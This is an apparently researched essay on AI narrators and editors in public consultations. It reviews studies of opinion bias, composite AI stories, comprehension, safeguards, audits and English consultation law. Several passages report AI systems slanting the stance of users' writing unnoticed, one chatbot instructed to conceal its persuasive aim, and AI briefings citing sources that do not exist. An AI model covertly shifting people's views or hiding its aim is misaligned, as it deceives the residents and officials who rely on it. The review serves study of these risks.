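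The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026), which announced the study, says that the models "consistently changed the direction of posts", but the main analysis included only rewrites that stayed on the same side as the original. The researchers reasonably assumed that people wouldn't publish a post that contradicted them. The rewrites therefore typically changed how strongly a post took its side. An opponent of the Tarnbridge plan might sound a little less opposed, and a supporter a little keener. Software did the scoring, so we don't know whether human readers would notice the change.

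A model's stated opinion on a topic was only moderately correlated with the bias it introduced when editing (r = 0.41), and on atheism the two pointed in opposite directions. Asking a chatbot for its opinion of a street closure would therefore be a poor test of whether it edits residents' letters about the closure even-handedly.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that AI edits changed the meaning of writing more than human edits did, even when the instructions were only to correct grammar. The AI edits affected the writing's stance and the type of argument it used. Users said they were satisfied with the result, but also that it had lost some of their voice and creativity.

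### From one post to a whole network

Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked what would happen if people kept reading each other's edited posts. They adapted a standard model of how opinions spread, in which each person repeatedly updates their opinion:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion their contacts seem to have

Here λ is stubbornness, between 0 and 1. AI comes in through the word "seem", because people see the edited posts and not what their contacts actually think. In the simplest version, the AI moves every expressed opinion a fixed fraction p of the way towards some point of its own. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence in the network is balanced, then:

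long-run shift in average opinion = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)p)

Suppose support for the Tarnbridge plan averages 50 out of 100, and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 70. The one-off bias is 2 points. With λ = 0.3, the long-run shift is 2 × 0.7 / 0.37, or about 3.8 points. It is about 9.5 points with λ = 0.1 and about 1.8 with λ = 0.5, which is slightly less than the one-off bias. Whether the network amplifies the bias depends on how easily people's friends influence them, which is an input to the model.

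In simulations on part of the Twitter network, with about 80,000 users, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That is the highest figure from a range of assumptions, and a ratio like this can be large partly because the one-off bias is tiny. The connections between users were real, but the opinions and their changes were simulated. Unlike social network users, most residents in a consultation write one response and never read anyone else's, so the one-off bias is the relevant figure for them.

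Where residents do read each other's comments, an AI system may also explain those comments to them. In the same paper, researchers copied the setup of an X feature that uses Grok to give context for a post, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's statements supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. The researchers traced most of the difference to one line in X's instructions, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that line, they could no longer detect the bias.

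That was one sentence in a public file, and researchers could find it by removing one instruction at a time. The changes a chatbot makes to people's drafts are harder to trace. Ruth Amory might write that builders won't carry cement from a car park eight minutes away, and a chatbot might turn this into a concern about "the economic impact on local businesses". She would probably accept the edit because it sounds more official. But only she knew about the cement, so her neighbours and the council would not read about it.

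## Whether AI-told stories help people understand and take part

When a chatbot replaces a shopkeeper's mention of cement with "the economic impact on local businesses", the response sounds official but loses the experience behind it. In 2025 a school district in North Carolina did nearly the opposite, publishing short first-person stories that an AI system had written from residents' comments so that people could learn what their neighbours had been through without reading thousands of comments.

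Stories like these can bring in people who would never finish a long document, but only if those people open the stories, understand them and respond.

### From 2,480 experiences to 124 stories

Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools has about 50,000 pupils and had not substantially changed its school boundaries for over 30 years. In 2024 it gathered about 8,400 survey responses and 170 hours of recorded discussion about redrawing them, partly to reduce the separation of richer and poorer children. Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe what happened to this material in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*. (Two of them work for the district, and it had hired five others as consultants.)

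The team divided the feedback into 15,104 quotations and kept the 2,480 that told a story or described a personal experience. A language model split each of these into scenes (what happened) and themes (how the speaker interpreted it). Other models listed more than a thousand overlapping themes, which a researcher cut to 190 with AI help. For each theme, the system picked three to five quotations and combined them into one story told by an invented parent, pupil or member of staff. The model had instructions to leave out school names, write at a ten-year-old's reading level and cite the original quotations. The processing cost about $250.

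People then read all 190 stories. They dropped 66, edited 44 and left 80 unchanged, trying to keep a balance between supporters and critics of the changes. The weakest part of the process was checking citations, which they did for only some stories, such as those with a surprising claim. When the researchers rated a sample of 20 AI-written stories, they judged the narrator believable in 97% of ratings but the citations correct in only 55%. They also disagreed about the citations more than about anything else, so even careful readers found them hard to check.

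The method also favoured concerns that people had expressed as experiences. Only about one quotation in six qualified, and 177 of the 301 themes on the final list had no story, mostly because there wasn't enough suitable material. Suppose one parent had worked out that a new bus route would be too expensive, and another had a child who got home late. The first parent's concern would probably get a heading, and the second parent's would get a story. Since people remember stories better than statistics, readers might remember the late child but not the cost.

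### What residents did with the stories

The district put the stories on the website where residents were already looking at maps of the proposed boundaries. Between February and May 2025, the story pages had 2,183 sessions. Of these, 1,675 lasted at least three seconds and 550 went beyond the landing page. Refreshing the page started a new session, so there were probably fewer visitors than sessions. Far fewer people seem to have explored the stories than had answered the survey the stories were based on.

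The average visit lasted 6.2 minutes, but the standard deviation was 60 minutes, so a few people who left the page open could account for much of that average. In sessions where people viewed stories, they saw about three of the 124.

There is little evidence that the stories drew in people who wouldn't have read a report. Only 16 sessions used the Spanish translation, although 31% of the district's pupils are Hispanic. This is a rough measure, since many of their parents probably read English well. The website didn't record visitors' education, and nobody compared the stories with an ordinary report, so we don't know how many people would have read one.

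Overney and colleagues also interviewed 21 community members who had volunteered to give more feedback. After reading their first story, 12 of them immediately told one of their own. That is useful in a consultation, because someone who thinks they have nothing to say about school boundaries may still talk at length about their daughter's bus. But one participant found 124 stories too many and would rather have known what percentage of people had a problem with transport. The three people most critical of the rezoning also talked least about the stories.

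### Trusting a parent who doesn't exist

To find out what kind of story works best, the researchers ran an experiment with 198 American parents from outside the district. Each parent read four pieces about diversity in schools, two favourable and two unfavourable. Three groups read AI-written stories, which consisted mostly of experiences for one group, mostly of opinions for another and of a mixture for the third. A fourth group read residents' own comments with minimal editing.

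On a scale from 1 to 5, parents rated their respect for the perspectives in experience-heavy stories at 3.72, compared with 3.29 for opinion-heavy ones. They rated their trust in the people behind the stories at 3.64 for experience-heavy stories and 3.26 for opinion-heavy ones. Mixed stories, the kind the district had published, did as well as experience-heavy ones on respect but had no clear advantage on trust.

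No version clearly changed parents' views on diversity more than the others did. But the experiment couldn't really show whether stories can build trust without slanting opinion, because everyone read equal numbers of stories from each side, so their effects on opinion would mostly have cancelled out. Each group also had only about 50 people, too few to detect effects as small as those in most of the framing studies.

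In a secondary analysis, readers also trusted the experience-heavy stories more than the real comments, by about a third of a point, although no single person had lived through the events in an AI-written story. Readers weren't good at telling which texts an AI had written. Of those who read the real comments, 28% thought an AI had written them, compared with 39% of those who read the experience-heavy stories.

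Participants rated their trust before they learned that an AI had written the stories, so the higher trust partly reflects a mistaken belief about who was speaking. The researchers then asked how they felt about this, but didn't ask them to rate their trust again. Many didn't mind, because the views still seemed realistic. Others were upset, including one who wrote "I feel I have been scammed".

Whether that trust is a benefit depends on what it leads people to believe. A composite story can correctly persuade a sceptical resident that some children have long journeys to school. But the story also implies that somebody like its narrator exists. Suppose that in Tarnbridge 10% of shopkeepers depend on customers who park at the door, 10% have a disabled relative who needs a lift to work, and 10% have a lease that is about to end. If these problems are unrelated, only one shopkeeper in 1,000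 has all three. An AI narrator could combine three real comments into one shopkeeper with all these problems, and readers might think that shopkeeper is typical.

One of the residents interviewed objected that "we've just created an avatar parent" and suggested a list of direct quotations instead. The experiment suggests that readers might trust such a list somewhat less, but they would be trusting real people.

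### What people learn from AI summaries

Anna Mowbray tested ChatGPT briefings for the University of Bath and found that they often cited papers, articles and websites that didn't exist. This was a more basic fault than their lack of personal testimony. However, the example she published of a nonexistent source, the British government's Net Zero Strategy, is real. The government published it in October 2021, so human checkers can also be wrong about whether a source exists.

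Mowbray judged the briefings without giving them to citizens, so we can't tell from the test whether people would have learned from them. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) did test readers. In their first experiment, 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike in either a ChatGPT summary or a blog post by experts, then answered factual questions. Those who read the AI summary scored higher (d = 0.48), and their average reader did better than about 68% of those who read the blog post.

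That comparison favored ChatGPT, because the researchers had given it the questions and answers and told it to cover them. The second experiment was fairer because it compared AI summaries with Wikipedia articles of similar length and used questions that readers could answer from any of the texts. The effect on recall was again 0.48. This appears to be the same experiment in which GPT-4o's default summaries shifted opinion by 0.14, so the summaries seem to have affected recall much more than opinion.

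Telling people that an AI had written the text or giving the text a political slant made no clear difference to how much they learned. Readers of the conservative version scored slightly higher on the quiz than readers of the default one. A council therefore can't take good quiz results as a sign that its summary is neutral.

These summaries were ordinary prose without podcast hosts or invented narrators. Karell and colleagues suggest that they worked because they had shorter sentences and were easier to read. That supports using AI to write clearly, but it isn't evidence that vividness helps.

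Other research found that people gain shallower knowledge from AI chatbots than from web searches. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* reports on seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people learned about a topic using one or the other. In the first, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. Across the experiments, chatbot users learned faster, but they offered fewer concrete facts and their advice was more alike. The researchers think their knowledge was shallower because they put less effort into assembling the information themselves.

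The two sets of results are compatible because the studies tested different tasks. Karell and colleagues gave people a finished text and asked them factual questions, whereas the chatbot studies had people write advice in their own words. Writing a consultation response is closer to the second task. Residents who read an AI summary might remember the 210 lost parking spaces better but send in thinner and more similar comments. That is still an improvement for someone who would otherwise have read nothing, but it could be a loss for someone like Ruth Amory, who would have gone through the council's plans street by street.

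### Whether people with less education benefit

Karell and colleagues found gains at every level of education and income. People who left school early benefit too, but if a summary helps everyone equally, the gap between them and graduates stays the same.

In a larger trial of plain language, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) at Google had 4,563 people read short texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, either in the original or as simplified by Google's Gemini. The share of correct answers rose from 44.3% with the originals to 48.2% with the simplified texts. Each question had five options, so people could get 20% right by guessing. If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, the share who knew it rose from about 30% to 35%.

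The gain was 14.6 points for medical research papers but only 3.5 for legal documents such as leases, which are probably closer to what a council publishes. Readers also became more confident, even in subjects where their scores hardly improved. The researchers warn that confidence is a poor measure of comprehension, so a council shouldn't judge a plain-language summary by asking residents whether it was clear.

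This trial provides little evidence about the people most likely to struggle to follow a long document. At most 3% of participants had left school without a high school diploma, and the researchers excluded anyone whose main language wasn't English. They also kept the texts short, because a pilot study had suggested that people search a long text for the answers instead of trying to understand it.

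Results were stronger for hospital letters. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite an invented letter telling a patient what treatment they had received and what to do next. They gave 341 Italian adults either the original or the rewrite, depending on whether their age was odd or even. The median score on five questions was 2 for the original and 4 for the rewrite.

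People with no background in healthcare gained most. Their median score rose from 1 to 3.5, while those with such a background went from 3 to 4. Education showed a different pattern. Graduates understood the AI version better than people who had left after middle school, but education made no clear difference with the original, perhaps because hardly anyone understood it. So rewriting a document can reduce the advantage of specialists and still help graduates more than people with little schooling. (About a quarter of participants never completed the comprehension questions, and they may well have been the ones who struggled.)

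The rewritten letter was almost as long as the original and had a similar readability score, which is based on the length of words and sentences. It probably helped readers more because GPT-4 had reorganised and explained the information. A council that runs its summary through a readability checker could miss the changes that help most.

### Listening instead of reading

Turning a text into audio can make it harder to understand. In *Parallel Corpus Analysis of Text and Audio Comprehension*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2025) had 487 people either read health information or hear a synthetic voice read it. For articles from a medical journal, readers answered 76% of questions correctly and listeners 58%. For instructions to patients, the figures were 86% and 66%. The participants were online workers whose jobs consist largely of reading, so people who find reading difficult might do better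 with audio than these participants did.

A podcast with two chatty hosts might also avoid some of this loss, because hosts can repeat and rephrase things. In *Investigating How AI-Generated Summaries and Podcasts Influence Knowledge Retention and Comprehension*, Johal (2026) compared a NotebookLM podcast with AI-written and human-written texts and found no clear difference in what business students understood right afterwards. This was an undergraduate honours project, so it is weak evidence either way.

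Most of the other evidence also comes from students. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a study by Rezvani of an American university course. Exam scores were higher in a semester with AI podcasts and study guides than in one without them, but two semesters can differ in many other ways. The paper adds that such research reports averages, so it can't yet show which students benefit. *Ears for examinations*, a 2026 study of AI revision podcasts for medical students, recommends them only as an addition to other material. It suggests building in pauses and supplying a one-page list of key points, which in Tarnbridge could include the parking figures.

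Students also have an exam to pass, which gives them a reason to keep listening, whereas a resident who gets bored can turn the podcast off.

### People who stay away because of the AI

Some people may be less likely to take part if they know AI is involved. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, with 1,850 people chosen to represent the German population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in a public deliberation, such as summarising content, checking facts or translating. The descriptions randomly assigned three of the tasks to an AI and three to a human.

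People were less willing to take part when an AI did the task (by about 0.15 standard deviations) and expected a worse discussion (by about 0.22). They had no clear preference about who checked the facts, but summarising was among the tasks they particularly disliked giving to AI. This is a problem for councils, because summarising is one of the main things they would want an AI narrator to do.

The reluctance was strongest among people who saw large risks or few benefits in AI, and largely absent among those who were positive about it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new divide in participation, separate from the familiar ones based on education and income.

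A drop of 0.15 would matter most where few people respond anyway. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 Tarnbridge residents would answer a consultation with a human-written briefing. If willingness to respond follows a bell curve, announcing an AI narrator would reduce that to about 76. To match the human-written version, the AI version would have to gain about 24 responses from people who would otherwise have stayed away. The North Carolina figures don't show that stories can do this, and stories can't improve understanding among people who never open the briefing.

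The real loss could be much smaller, since the Germans were reacting to a description and had nothing to try out. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch mention that Tessler and colleagues (2024) found people more satisfied with AI facilitation than with human facilitation. Most of the residents interviewed in North Carolina also accepted the AI once they heard how much feedback there was and that people had checked the stories. The German experiment didn't offer that arrangement, because each task went to either an AI or a human. (The residents were talking to the researchers who had built the system, though, so they may have been polite.)

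Proposals in Kirklees scored higher with an AI assistant, and clearer text also brought gains, which are reasons to keep trying. But so far the evidence is stronger for using AI to make documents plainer than for using it to tell stories, and it doesn't show that either brings in many new participants.

Even if as many people joined as left, the two groups would probably have different opinions. That may not matter much in a consultation on a street closure, but in one on a new data centre, an AI narrator could put off the residents most likely to object.

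## Which safeguards reduce the narrator's influence

A council that still wants an AI narrator can try to limit its influence at every stage, from choosing the evidence to answering complaints afterwards. It is useful for a safeguard to make residents discount the artery analogy, but it may do more harm than good if it also makes them discount the 160 new parking spaces.

### Choosing the evidence

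Organisers of citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls already rely on advisory groups for this. An assembly's advisory group generally includes campaigners from both sides, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Background on Citizens' Assemblies*. NORC's *America in One Room* gives an example from September 2019, when 523 American voters met for a weekend to discuss national policy. They read printed arguments for and against each proposal. Policy experts from both parties had helped to prepare and vet these arguments, according to Participedia.

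The method works because people on opposing sides notice different omissions. A trader on Tarnbridge's advisory group would ask where builders are supposed to load cement, and a parent would ask about the exhaust. The group can't read every chatbot answer in advance, though, so it can only approve the facts the chatbot draws on and check a sample of its answers.

Organisers sometimes cite participants' ratings as evidence that their briefings are neutral. In a question-and-answer sheet about a climate poll from the Stanford Woods Institute, part of the reply to a question about the experts' neutrality is that experts and briefing materials "uniformly get very high ratings".

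A residents' assembly in Liverpool shows why ratings aren't enough. In March 2025 its members spent four days writing a charter on the use of data and AI in the region. Beckett and Fryer-Smith (2025), in *Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation*, explain that the organisers deliberately began with the benefits. On the first day, members heard from the health service, the regional authority and the university, which were all likely to sign the charter. The second day was meant to balance this, but half the tables discussed benefits and half discussed harms, so many members spent very little time on the risks. The organisers added a session on risks on the third day, but by then many members had already decided that AI was a good thing.

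Even so, 50 of the 52 members who answered the survey agreed that the information was fair and balanced, and nobody disagreed. The evaluators could follow 28 people's views of AI from start to finish. Fourteen became more positive, three became more negative, five stayed the same, and the other six had started with no opinion. These changes may have been reasonable, since members said they had not known about the benefits before. There was no comparison group that heard about the risks first, so nobody can tell how much the order mattered.

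Liverpool had advisory groups, but the people at its launch event mostly wanted more access to data, and some of them suggested involving more people with doubts about AI. The organisers set the second day's agenda only after the first day had ended, and the evaluators recommended finalising speakers' slides and speeches in advance. An event can be unbalanced even if an advisory group approved a balanced plan. The risk is greater with a chatbot because it writes a new text for each question.

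### Frames, analogies and figures

Once people have agreed on the evidence, the most promising safeguard in the text itself is to present opposing frames together. In the experiments on competing frames, two strong frames roughly cancelled each other out. The Tarnbridge summary could cover traffic, trade and children's health, and the council could vary which comes first between readers. Each reader would still be swayed more by the first topic, but the order wouldn't sway the whole town in the same direction.

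This fails if the chosen frames are too similar, as in the European pensions briefing, or if one is much stronger than the other. It also doesn't address concerns that nobody thought to include.

An analogy can come with its limits and a rival:

> Supporters compare the centre to a blocked artery because cars queue in Bridge Street. Unlike blood, which has to pass through an artery, some drivers could take the bus. Opponents call the parking a lifeline because some customers depend on it. A lifeline has no substitute, but the plan includes 160 new spaces eight minutes away.

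Suppose the artery analogy alone would raise support by 0.11 standard deviations. If the two effects add up, a lifeline analogy of equal strength would cancel this out, and one half as strong would leave a shift of about 0.055. The evidence is indirect because it comes from experiments on competing frames, not on analogies with caveats. Readers might also remember both analogies but forget both caveats, which would leave them with two loaded comparisons instead of one.

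Judging by the experiment in which people imagined a typical review, context makes statistics easier to remember, but someone has to choose the context. Suppose Tarnbridge has 1,000 public parking spaces, 300 of them in the centre. The trial would remove 210 of those 300, or 70%. It would also add 160 spaces, so the town as a whole would lose 50 of its 1,000, or 5%. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who sees only one will get a distorted idea of the plan. The summary should give both, and the survey should repeat them beside the parking question.

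Telling stories in neutral language may also help, since neutral stories had no clear remaining effect after people learned that they didn't apply. But an AI system would have to rewrite what people said. If Ruth Amory is angry about the plan, removing the anger from her account makes it less accurate.

### Links to sources

Linking each claim to its source lets readers check it. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck argues more broadly that when governments use AI to condense what citizens say, people should be able to trace the summaries back to the evidence, and those represented should be able to contest them. The same standard would suit a briefing, though this proposal is untested.

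Links help only if they lead to the right place, and the citations in the North Carolina stories often didn't. Even correct links can't show readers that an analogy is loaded or that a fact is missing.

Staff can find missing facts by listing every fact the advisory group approved and marking which ones appear in each summary. If the 210 lost spaces appear in 95 of 100 versions and the 160 new ones in only 60, staff will see that the new spaces are left out more often, even though every link in every version works.

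### Labels that say "AI-generated"

The easiest safeguard to apply when people receive the text is a label saying that an AI system wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each person read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers randomly assigned people to be told that the author was an expert AI model, that the author was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author.

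The messages moved support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a margin of error from −1.73 to 1.96. About 95% of the people who saw the label believed it, so they hadn't ignored it. The AI label also made no clear difference compared with the human label, except that older people responded less well to the AI label.

Earlier research had been less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people judged AI-labeled arguments to be less persuasive than identical human-labeled ones, and another in which the penalty was minimal. The inconsistency may be partly because people's ratings of a message don't reliably show whether it changes their minds. Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in opinion directly.

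Pictures may be different. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling an AI-generated image reduced belief in its implied claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. It would therefore be worth labeling an AI picture of a sunny, car-free Bridge Street. But labels can also make people doubt true information, as *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found with headlines, including accurate and human-written ones.

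### Saying what the chatbot is trying to do

A label matters even less in a conversation, because people already know they are talking to a machine. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw no label, some saw a prominent AI label, and some saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to conceal its aim.

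| What people saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

In every group, 98% or 99% of participants knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot, so the label gave them almost no new information. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one. The instructions did give participants new information, and they cut the effect roughly in half. Participants who saw the instructions also argued back more and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

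This is the largest reduction any of these safeguards achieved, but it doesn't transfer easily to Tarnbridge. If nobody has told the narrator to persuade, disclosing its instructions would reveal no such order, even if its answers are slanted. The council does have an aim, because it is proposing the closure, and it could put a notice above the chat: "The council proposes this plan and chose the documents this assistant uses." That would be honest and cost nothing, but the experiment doesn't show whether such a mild statement would have any effect, because part of the reduction may have come from learning that the chatbot had orders to hide its purpose.

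### Warnings about bias

A warning goes further than a label by giving people a reason to be careful. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each discussed with ChatGPT a mistaken economic belief, such as the idea that a government's budget works like a household's. Without a warning, the conversation weakened the belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When people had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from the other side, the belief weakened by 0.86 points, or 28% less.

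People who saw this warning wrote more and argued more. But ChatGPT had been told to stay truthful and defend the consensus among academic economists, so the warning mostly helped people keep mistaken beliefs. Among those who had strongly held a mistaken belief, 34% of people who weren't warned completely reversed it, compared with 22% of people who were. If a council told residents to distrust its narrator, it might similarly reduce the influence of both the narrator's slant and its facts.

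Warnings made no difference in two other experiments, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The 2,582 participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty while an AI system suggested how to finish their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the AI's position, even when they were warned about its bias before or after writing. Williams-Ceci, one of the researchers, called this very surprising, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

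The tasks may explain the difference. In the economics experiment, people could argue with the chatbot. The writing assistant influenced people partly because they included its suggestions in their own text, and people find it harder to resist an argument after making it themselves. So a warning might help residents who question the council's chatbot but do little for those who let it draft their response.

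Vicente and Matute (2026) had more success with medical decisions in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants were less likely to follow wrong advice when the researchers emphasised how often the AI was wrong rather than how often it was right. Both groups got equivalent figures, so this safeguard is itself a frame. But medical advice can be plainly wrong, whereas the artery analogy is only one-sided. For a frame, marking the loaded passage itself is the more relevant remedy, and this seemed to work with material about climate change.

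### Time with human witnesses

A witness can supply what the narrator left out and answer questions about it. Chwalisz and colleagues consider the testimony of people affected by the abortion laws one of the most consequential moments of the Irish Citizens' Assembly on abortion. They doubt AI-generated testimony could have had the same effect, and they object to using simulated stakeholders as a substitute for people with direct experience.

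That may well be right, but testimony this powerful is also a vivid story, and if Ruth Amory gave it, members could easily remember it longer than the survey of shoppers. Witnesses can also be as one-sided as any chatbot. In Liverpool, the evaluators found that speakers didn't always make clear whether they were presenting facts or opinions. Some members suggested hearing about risks and benefits on the same day. In Tarnbridge, that would mean hearing from Ruth Amory and the parent of a child with asthma in the same session, with the survey figures in front of members.

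### Records and complaints

After the briefing, outsiders can investigate only what the council has kept. In *Before the assembly*, DemocracyNext asks assembly organisers to publish agendas, briefing documents, evidence submissions and recordings of the people who gave evidence. A council using an AI narrator would also need to publish the narrator's instructions, the model and version, and the date of every change. A private log should contain each question, the passages the search returned, and the answer.

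Tsirtsis and colleagues traced Grok's slant on abortion to a line in its published instructions. But publishing instructions doesn't help with a slant that comes from training. Auditors also can't tell from logs how an outdated model would respond today, so they need the old version to remain available. Logs of residents' questions may also contain personal information, which the council would have to remove before sharing them.

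The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) recommends audits, public registers of automated systems and clear ways for citizens to seek redress. It cites the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, which began in 2022 and explains how to object to a decision made with an algorithm. Of the 50 uses of AI that the OECD studied, 32 were pilots or one-off projects. Short projects could easily end before anyone has organised the records.

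Complaints are best at catching factual errors. Someone who knows that a car park is eight minutes away will notice if the chatbot says three. Hardly anyone will complain about a slant they haven't noticed, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the chatbot is balanced, as are Liverpool's high ratings. In a six-week consultation, the council has to correct an error within days and send the correction to people who received the wrong answer. It can do that only if it has logged who they were, which is another reason to settle the privacy rules beforehand.

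### Which safeguards have the best evidence

The table ranks the safeguards by how good the evidence is that they reduce a slant. AI labels on text come last because good evidence shows they have little or no effect.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it reduces influence |
|---|---|
| Revealing a chatbot's aim and instructions | A large randomised experiment, in which it halved the effect |
| Opposing frames together | Several randomised experiments |
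| Warnings about bias | Randomised experiments with conflicting results |
| Neutral stories, context for statistics | A few experiments on made-up companies and products |
| Advisory review, human witnesses | Long use in real assemblies, but without comparison groups |
| Paired analogies, source links, published records, complaints | Mostly reasoning from related research |
| AI labels on text | Large randomised experiments showing little or no effect |

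None of these experiments took place in a real consultation. Organisers routinely use advisory groups and witnesses, but the evidence doesn't show how much slant they remove. Opposing frames are probably the best choice for Tarnbridge, because they work even if the narrator has no hidden aim and they add information instead of spreading distrust. An advisory group would still have to make sure that the frames really are opposed.

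### Auditing the Tarnbridge briefing

The council could also test its own briefing before publishing it. Developers' tests for political bias can't replace this, because they don't cover the narrator's habits, such as reusing the same analogy.

Staff would begin by asking the AI system the same plain question 100 times, with the model and instructions fixed. If 70 answers contain the artery analogy, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 9 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 61% and 79%, which is precise enough to show that the system regularly uses the analogy. Staff should then repeat the test with questions that a shopkeeper or a worried parent might ask.

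Next, a supporter and an opponent of the plan would read the answers separately. For each one, they would note the opening frame, any analogies, and whether it leans towards the plan. Suppose they agree about the lean in 80 cases out of 100. If each of them says that half the answers lean towards the plan, they would agree on about 50 by luck. A standard measure called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

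A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.6 is reasonable but not excellent. The 20 disagreements are worth reading closely, because council staff might well have missed a phrase that the supporter considers neutral and the opponent considers loaded.

The reviewers can show that the text leans, but not whether it changes anyone's mind. For that, staff would randomly assign pilot readers a version with the artery, the lifeline or neither, and compare their opinions. The number of readers needed for each version is roughly:

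n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The gap between GPT-4o's default history summaries and Wikipedia was d = 0.14, which requires 15.7 / 0.0196, or about 800 readers per version. The deliberately liberal version had an effect of d = 0.28, which requires about 200, because doubling the effect cuts the number of readers needed to a quarter. Testing three versions for a typical slant, with 800 readers each, takes about 2,400 people.

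Suppose the council finds them, and those who read the artery version rate the plan 2.8 points higher than those who read the plain one. With a spread of 20 points, the margin of error is about 2 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from 0.8 to 4.8 points. The council would know that the analogy raises ratings, but not whether it raises them enough to matter.

To show that the briefing is neutral, the council would have to decide in advance the largest slant it would accept and then show that any slant is smaller. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this when they ruled out an effect of the AI label larger than 3.7 points. The council would need about 870 readers per version to have an 80% chance of showing that a truly neutral briefing is within 0.14 standard deviations of the plain text.

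Asking for opinions both before and after reading reduces the number of readers needed. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.7, about 410 readers per version give as precise an estimate as 800 asked only afterwards. Gallegos and colleagues used this approach and planned for 500 people per label to detect a difference of 3 points. Councils that use the same AI system could also share an audit. Eight councils could each recruit 100 readers per version, but they would learn about the system's average slant, not about the artery in Tarnbridge.

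A citizens' assembly is far too small to run this test on its own members. With 100 members split between two versions, the test could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.56 or more, and would have about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.14. The Institute for Government puts the usual maximum at around 150 members, which would raise that chance only to about 14%. Members also normally all receive the same briefing, so there are no two versions to compare. The organisers would have to test the briefing on other people beforehand or rely on the repeated answers and the two opposing reviewers, which don't require pilot readers.

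## What the law requires of official information

A council that skips all of these safeguards may be breaking the law, depending on where it is and what its AI narrator leaves out. The most useful rulings on mostly accurate but misleading briefings come from England and concern documents that officials wrote.

### Fair consultation in England

English law imposes no general duty to consult people before making a decision that affects them. A duty can come from a particular statute, or from a promise or an established practice. But a public body that does consult has to do it properly, even if nothing obliged it to start. Courts judge this by four requirements, which a barrister put forward in a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent:

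- The body consults while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
- It gives enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond.
- It allows enough time.
- It takes the responses conscientiously into account.

Of the four Gunning requirements for a fair consultation, the most important for briefings is that the public body give enough reasons for its proposal to allow an informed response. The UK Supreme Court endorsed all four in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), the leading case on consultations that leave out alternatives.

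Until 2013, central government paid for a discount on council tax for people on low incomes. It then told each council to run its own scheme, with about 10% less money. Haringey, in north London, proposed to cut the discount for people of working age by about a fifth, and sent a letter and a booklet to the 36,000 households receiving the discount. The booklet described the government's cut and continued, "This means Haringey claimants will lose on average approximately £1 in every £5".

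But Haringey could have raised council tax, cut other services or drawn on its reserves of £76.8 million, and 58% of English councils did cover some or all of the shortfall in other ways. The booklet mentioned none of these options. Its first question was whether all claimants of working age should share the cut equally.

The words "this means" were misleading because they made the council's choice look like a consequence of the government's, though the figures themselves weren't the problem. Lord Reed, one of the judges, wrote that the booklet presented the reduction "as if it were the inevitable consequence" of the government's cuts. Barisione found the same pattern in the European pensions briefing, which made later retirement seem unavoidable.

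Haringey received 1,287 responses. The judgment mentions about ten that suggested cutting services and 11 that suggested raising council tax. Nobody can tell how many such responses a better booklet would have produced. The lower courts had thought the alternatives were obvious even without one. Lord Wilson disagreed, because the council had in effect told people that the alternatives were irrelevant. He also doubted that they could have guessed why the council had rejected them.

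A council can meet this duty in a few lines. Lord Wilson called Birmingham's account of the alternatives to a similar proposed cut fair. The council said it could raise council tax by about 4.4%, reduce services or do some of both, and explained why each would be difficult.

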